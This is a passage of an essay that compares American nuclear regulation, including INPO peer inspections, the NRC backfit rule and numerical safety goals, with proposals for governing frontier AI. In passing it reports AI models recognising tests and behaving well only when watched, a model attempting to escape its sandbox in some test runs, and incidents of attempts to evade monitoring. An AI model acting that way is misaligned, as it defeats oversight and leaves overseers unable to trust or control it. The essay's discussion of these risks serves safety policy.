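Even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war could have outweighed the lives that more reactors would have saved. In Lang's steady-growth scenario, extra reactors would have prevented 4.2 million deaths by 2015. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. If the extra reactors had raised the chance of a war that deadly by more than about 0.08 percentage points, the expected deaths would have exceeded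 the lives saved. Activists were therefore right to consider proliferation, whether or not they judged the size of the risk correctly.

It is uncertain how much civilian nuclear power adds to the risk that nuclear weapons will spread. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now, and most of those built their first bombs in dedicated military programmes. Two political scientists have reached different conclusions about the link. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. But Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire the bomb, partly because those programmes attracted scrutiny and made sanctions more costly. Reactors have also destroyed weapons material,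 as when American power stations used fuel made from 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian warheads between 1993 and 2013.

The risk of nuclear proliferation does little to justify the rules that critics blame for stopping American reactors. The United States already had the bomb, and safety measures such as separating the cables in an Alabama plant did nothing to prevent anyone else from getting it. Governments dealt with the risk mainly through inspections and limits on the sale of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, while many countries went on building power stations.

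This history makes the contrast between nuclear power and AI less sharp than Alexander makes it. Nuclear power also carried some chance of a disaster far worse than any reactor accident, and he still thinks the world should have built more of it. He can defend treating the two differently if he thinks AI is much more likely to cause such a disaster, or that humanity could recover from a nuclear war but not from a hostile superintelligence. Either defense depends on estimates of how likely and how permanent the damage would be, which the Kelly rule doesn't provide.

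## What does the nuclear record suggest about how to write AI rules?

Supporters of AI regulation also draw on nuclear history. After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners began to inspect one another's plants, and the plants became much more reliable. Some people now want AI companies to inspect one another too, and others want governments to demand evidence of safety before a company releases a model. Critics of nuclear overregulation have their own ideas about how to write rules, and most of these ideas are compatible with strict safety standards.

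### Inspectors from other power stations

In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The presidential commission on the accident had told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" while the government set strict rules. Every company that operates an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO. The members fund it through dues, and their chief executives hold most of its board seats.

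INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, describes teams of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third come from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it watches operators handle simulated emergencies.

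Each plant gets a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a much reduced safety margin). Once a year, INPO's president tells the chief executives every plant's grade at a private meeting. Around 2010, about 40 percent of the grades were 1s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

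According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), if a company ignores the inspectors, INPO takes the problem to the company's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would make it hard for the company to get insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's reports.

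### Did the inspections work?

In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' combined radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined, so researchers have no similar American plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also demanded better training after 1979. In 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that competitive electricity markets and sales of plants to larger operators raised output by about 10 percent. But according to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, a 1998 MIT study found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO probably deserves a good part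 of the credit.

INPO also failed to prevent some serious problems. By 1985, when INPO was more than five years old, TVA's reactors were in such poor condition that TVA shut them down for years. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had missed the hole too, and had let the owner postpone the inspection that found it.

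### Why reactor owners listened

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the best-known explanation of INPO's influence. After Three Mile Island, every owner knew that an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care how the others trained their operators. Rees argues that self-regulation can work remarkably well under these conditions, but he also thinks INPO needed the NRC's power behind it.

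A case from Pennsylvania supports him. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company's directors that its management had not changed enough, and its two top executives left within months. INPO's criticism was harder to ignore when the plant was closed and losing money.

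Industry executives tend to give the NRC less credit. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to pressure among chief executives, not to federal penalties. Devanney, the critic of radiation rules, credits a liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, which makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. This gives them a financial reason to police each other, but it is unlikely to be why they founded INPO, because in 1979 the maximum contribution was only $5 million per reactor. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988.

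The NRC also came to rely on INPO. According to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted government inspections of how companies managed their plants, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO instead. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, now defends plans for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's safety culture. But Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's test-reactor programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the new reactors could therefore get less scrutiny from both bodies.

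### An INPO for AI

The political scientist David Victor proposed an AI version of INPO in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He discloses that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board but is not an employee. He says regulation has two jobs. One is to learn about new risks and help companies avoid them, and the other is to set binding rules with penalties. INPO does the first, and Victor thinks AI companies could begin doing it without waiting for Congress.

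Victor's consortium would start with a few large companies working in the United States and expand later. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from its members, but AI companies will not want to lend their best engineers or reveal their methods to rivals. Victor would therefore hire reviewers at salaries high enough to keep them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Victor thinks these evaluators would do a job similar to INPO's but would not be independent enough.

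The table compares the conditions that helped INPO with those in the AI industry.

| | Reactor owners after 1979 | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of another company's accident | Less public trust in every plant | Perhaps the same, but also a chance to win its customers |
| Available experts | Thousands of people at similar plants | Far fewer, and their employers guard their methods |
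| Insurance | Required, and hard to get without INPO | No general requirement for frontier developers |
| Government threat | The NRC could shut a plant | Fines in Europe and some states, and occasional federal orders |

Companies that police themselves may go easy on one another, and the oil-spill commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes that failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. It ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The commission concluded that self-policing should supplement government oversight but never replace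 it. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, has called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

Victor accepts much of this. He told KPBS that almost every successful case of self-regulation had a government ready to step in, and that the US government's reluctance to regulate AI is therefore a huge risk. The export controls of June 2026 were a kind of threat, but no standard had been published, so companies could not know how to avoid another order. Reactor owners had a much clearer idea of what would get them into trouble with the NRC.

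Competition could be a bigger problem. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj also calls AI companies hostages of one another, partly because one company's recklessness may push the others to follow. Reactor owners did not have this problem in 1979, because a utility in Ohio that skimped on training could not take customers from one in Georgia. An AI company that spends three months on peer review may lose business to a rival that doesn't. INPO kept its members when many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, but reactor owners all sell the same electricity and have few trade secrets to protect.

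INPO's experience is also mostly with running a technology safely, whereas Victor points out that inventing AI can be dangerous. An AI version of INPO could check whether a company secures its models, monitors its agents and learns from its mistakes. Its reviewers would have much less experience to draw on when a company trained a model unlike any before it.

### Running an AI lab like a reactor

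David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead, wants companies to be much more cautious. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. In an essay for The Atlantic in the autumn of 2026, he called OpenAI's culture "broken". He says the company's practice of releasing products quickly and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he wants AI companies to hire safety experts from industries that manage dangerous systems.

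According to the headline of Chen's article, Robinson wants AI "regulated like nuclear power plants", but the passages Chen quotes are about how companies should run their labs. Robinson asks for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Companies could follow this advice voluntarily, or a law could require it.

Redundancy works well only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose a lab puts three barriers between an AI agent and the internet, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if a single configuration error disables all three once in 10,000 attempts, the agent gets out about 100 times as often. The Browns Ferry cable fire was a failure of this kind. Robinson warns that models are getting better at detecting tests. If a model behaves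 well only when it knows someone is testing it, more tests of the same kind will add no protection.

A stricter proposal, "affirmative safety", would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits that a regulator had set in advance. Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set it out in a 2024 paper, one of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed. Developers could use evidence about what a model does, how it works inside and how they trained it, and about the company's security and emergency plans.

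Like the strong precautionary principle, affirmative safety would stop a company from going ahead until it had made its case. But the company would have to show only that the risk is low, not that its product is harmless, so affirmative safety avoids part of Andreessen's objection. Showing that a risk is low can still take a lot of testing. If a system passes n tests without a failure, its developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A company can automate that many tests, but the result means little if people use the system in ways the tests didn't cover.

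### Learning from an imperfect comparison

Many critics say AI and nuclear technology are too different for one to teach us about the other. AI is software, which inspectors can't detect as they can uranium. It also changes faster, has many more uses, and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, such as those of nuclear deterrence, and it can make ambitious ideas easier to discuss because governments once considered similar ones. It can also show what won't work. For example, scholars who studied international inspections of nuclear material concluded that software would be much harder to monitor, and some now propose tracking advanced chips instead.

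Some of the works on domestic safety in her review recommend combining private auditors with government testing of the most dangerous systems. Another examines nuclear liability law as a model for liability in AI disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must help pay for a catastrophe at any owner's reactor. If frontier AI developers had to do the same for each other, each would have a stronger reason to want the others inspected.

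This group's optimism may partly result from how Hatz chose the works. She included only research that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI governance. She searched journals, preprints and policy reports, but the overregulation argument appears mostly in blogs, interviews and newspaper columns. Her summary of the domestic group does not mention the rising cost of reactors, so readers need to consider the critics' proposals alongside it.

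### Settling the rules before construction

The critics' best-supported proposal is to settle the rules before anyone starts building. American crews spent years redoing work on half-finished reactors, while French builders had stable rules and much smaller cost increases. Vogtle and V.C. Summer show that an approved design doesn't guarantee a cheap plant, but that doesn't justify changing the rules during construction.

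This would be easier for AI than it was for reactors. Training runs are short, so a government could let each one finish under the rules in force when it began and apply new rules to the next. The public would wait months for the added protection, instead of up to ten years for a reactor. An exception for newly discovered dangers would cover emergencies.

AI has one of the measurements this needs. Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how many calculations it will take, and so tell which of the existing European and American rules will apply. But the number of calculations is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Regulators who care about dangerous abilities have to test for them after the developer has spent most of the money, but they could at least publish the tests and passing scores in advance.

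### A cost test for later changes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the sociologist Elizabeth Nichols argue in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that piling on safety measures is often not an effective way to make a plant safer, which is a reason to limit later changes. Under a rule dating from 1985, before the NRC orders a backfit (a change to a plant it has already approved), its staff generally have to show that the change would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justifies the cost. The NRC can order a change whatever the cost if a plant needs it to comply with existing rules or to be adequately safe. A federal appeals court threw out the first version of the rule in 1987 because it didn't make this exception clear, and the NRC rewrote it the next year.

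As an example, a new backup pump might cut a plant's chance of a severe accident from 1 in 20,000 a year to 1 in 40,000. If such an accident would give the surrounding population a combined dose of 5 million rem, the pump prevents an average of 125 rem a year. The NRC values each rem at about $5,200, so the benefit is $650,000 a year, or about $20 million over 30 years. A $10 million pump would pass the cost test and a $50 million pump would fail. (A full analysis would also count property damage and discount future benefits.)

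The rule has affected the NRC's decisions. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended filters for the emergency vents of American reactors similar to Fukushima's, although the benefits they could calculate were smaller than the cost. In 2013 the commissioners required stronger vents but not the filters. Nobody can say whether the rule would have prevented the cost increases of the 1970s, because the NRC added the cost test only after utilities had finished or cancelled most of their reactors.

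A backfit rule for AI would apply to orders to change or withdraw a model already on sale. The developer could estimate the cost of complying from its sales. Testers could measure how often a method of bypassing the model's safeguards works, but the regulator would also need to know how many people would use it to cause harm and how much harm they would cause, and nobody has good figures for either. If a law required a full cost-benefit analysis, regulators might lose most cases because costs are easier to measure than benefits. A more workable law would require the agency to describe the flaw and show that the change fixes it, and the order would expire after a few months unless the agency produced better evidence.

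### How safe is safe enough?

In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death, and a plant's operation no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer. The NRC also uses a simpler benchmark, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core will be damaged. If all 94 American reactors exactly met this benchmark, one core would be damaged about every 106 years.

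Numerical goals can address the complaint that ALARA sets no point at which a builder can stop adding protection. If a plant is already much safer than the goal, a regulator needs a good reason to ask for more. The NRC uses its goals as a guide for writing rules, and a plant doesn't lose its licence just for missing one. Affirmative safety would set binding limits on risk, so it would be stricter in this respect than American reactor law.

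A regulator could not calculate AI's risk from failure rates, as engineers do for a reactor, but forecasts can show what a goal like the NRC's would mean for AI. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, so a limit of 0.1 percent of that risk would be about 1 in 130,000 a year. The superforecasters surveyed in 2026 gave a median chance of 0.1 percent that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. For the average person, that is a risk of at least 1 in 40,000 a year, or about three times the limit. AI would therefore fail such a goal even by the estimate of a group that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. But these forecasts are opinions, and a regulator couldn't use them to tell whether one model was safer than another.

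Goals for narrower risks are more practical. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs. A regulator could set a limit on that rate if companies agreed on the test, since a test designed to elicit escape attempts will produce more of them than ordinary work. Unlike a valve, which fails at the same rate whether or not it is being inspected, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and the regulator would have to allow for that.

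### Removing old rules

Critics of the regulatory ratchet want agencies to review their old rules regularly. The NRC has sometimes done this. In 2003 it stopped requiring recombiners, devices that slowly remove hydrogen after a cooling failure, because research showed that they would do little in the most dangerous accidents. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings at Fukushima eight years later, but recombiners would have worked far too slowly to prevent them. The NRC could judge the value of recombiners because researchers had studied how much hydrogen different accidents release.

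AI rules need review sooner than nuclear rules because they go out of date faster. A training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations will cover more companies as chips get cheaper, while better training methods will let developers build equally capable models below it. A legislature could require the regulator to reconsider such thresholds every two years and to publish its reasons if it keeps them.

Reviewers would need to know what each rule costs and which problems it has caught. INPO collects this kind of operating data for reactors, from the performance of single components to each plant's monthly output, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). AI companies have begun to collect similar information. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to evade monitoring.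 But 20,000 incidents would be one in 100 if there were 2 million runs, and one in 100,000 if there were 2 billion. Companies would therefore have to report the number of runs as well. They would also have to agree in advance on what counts as an incident.
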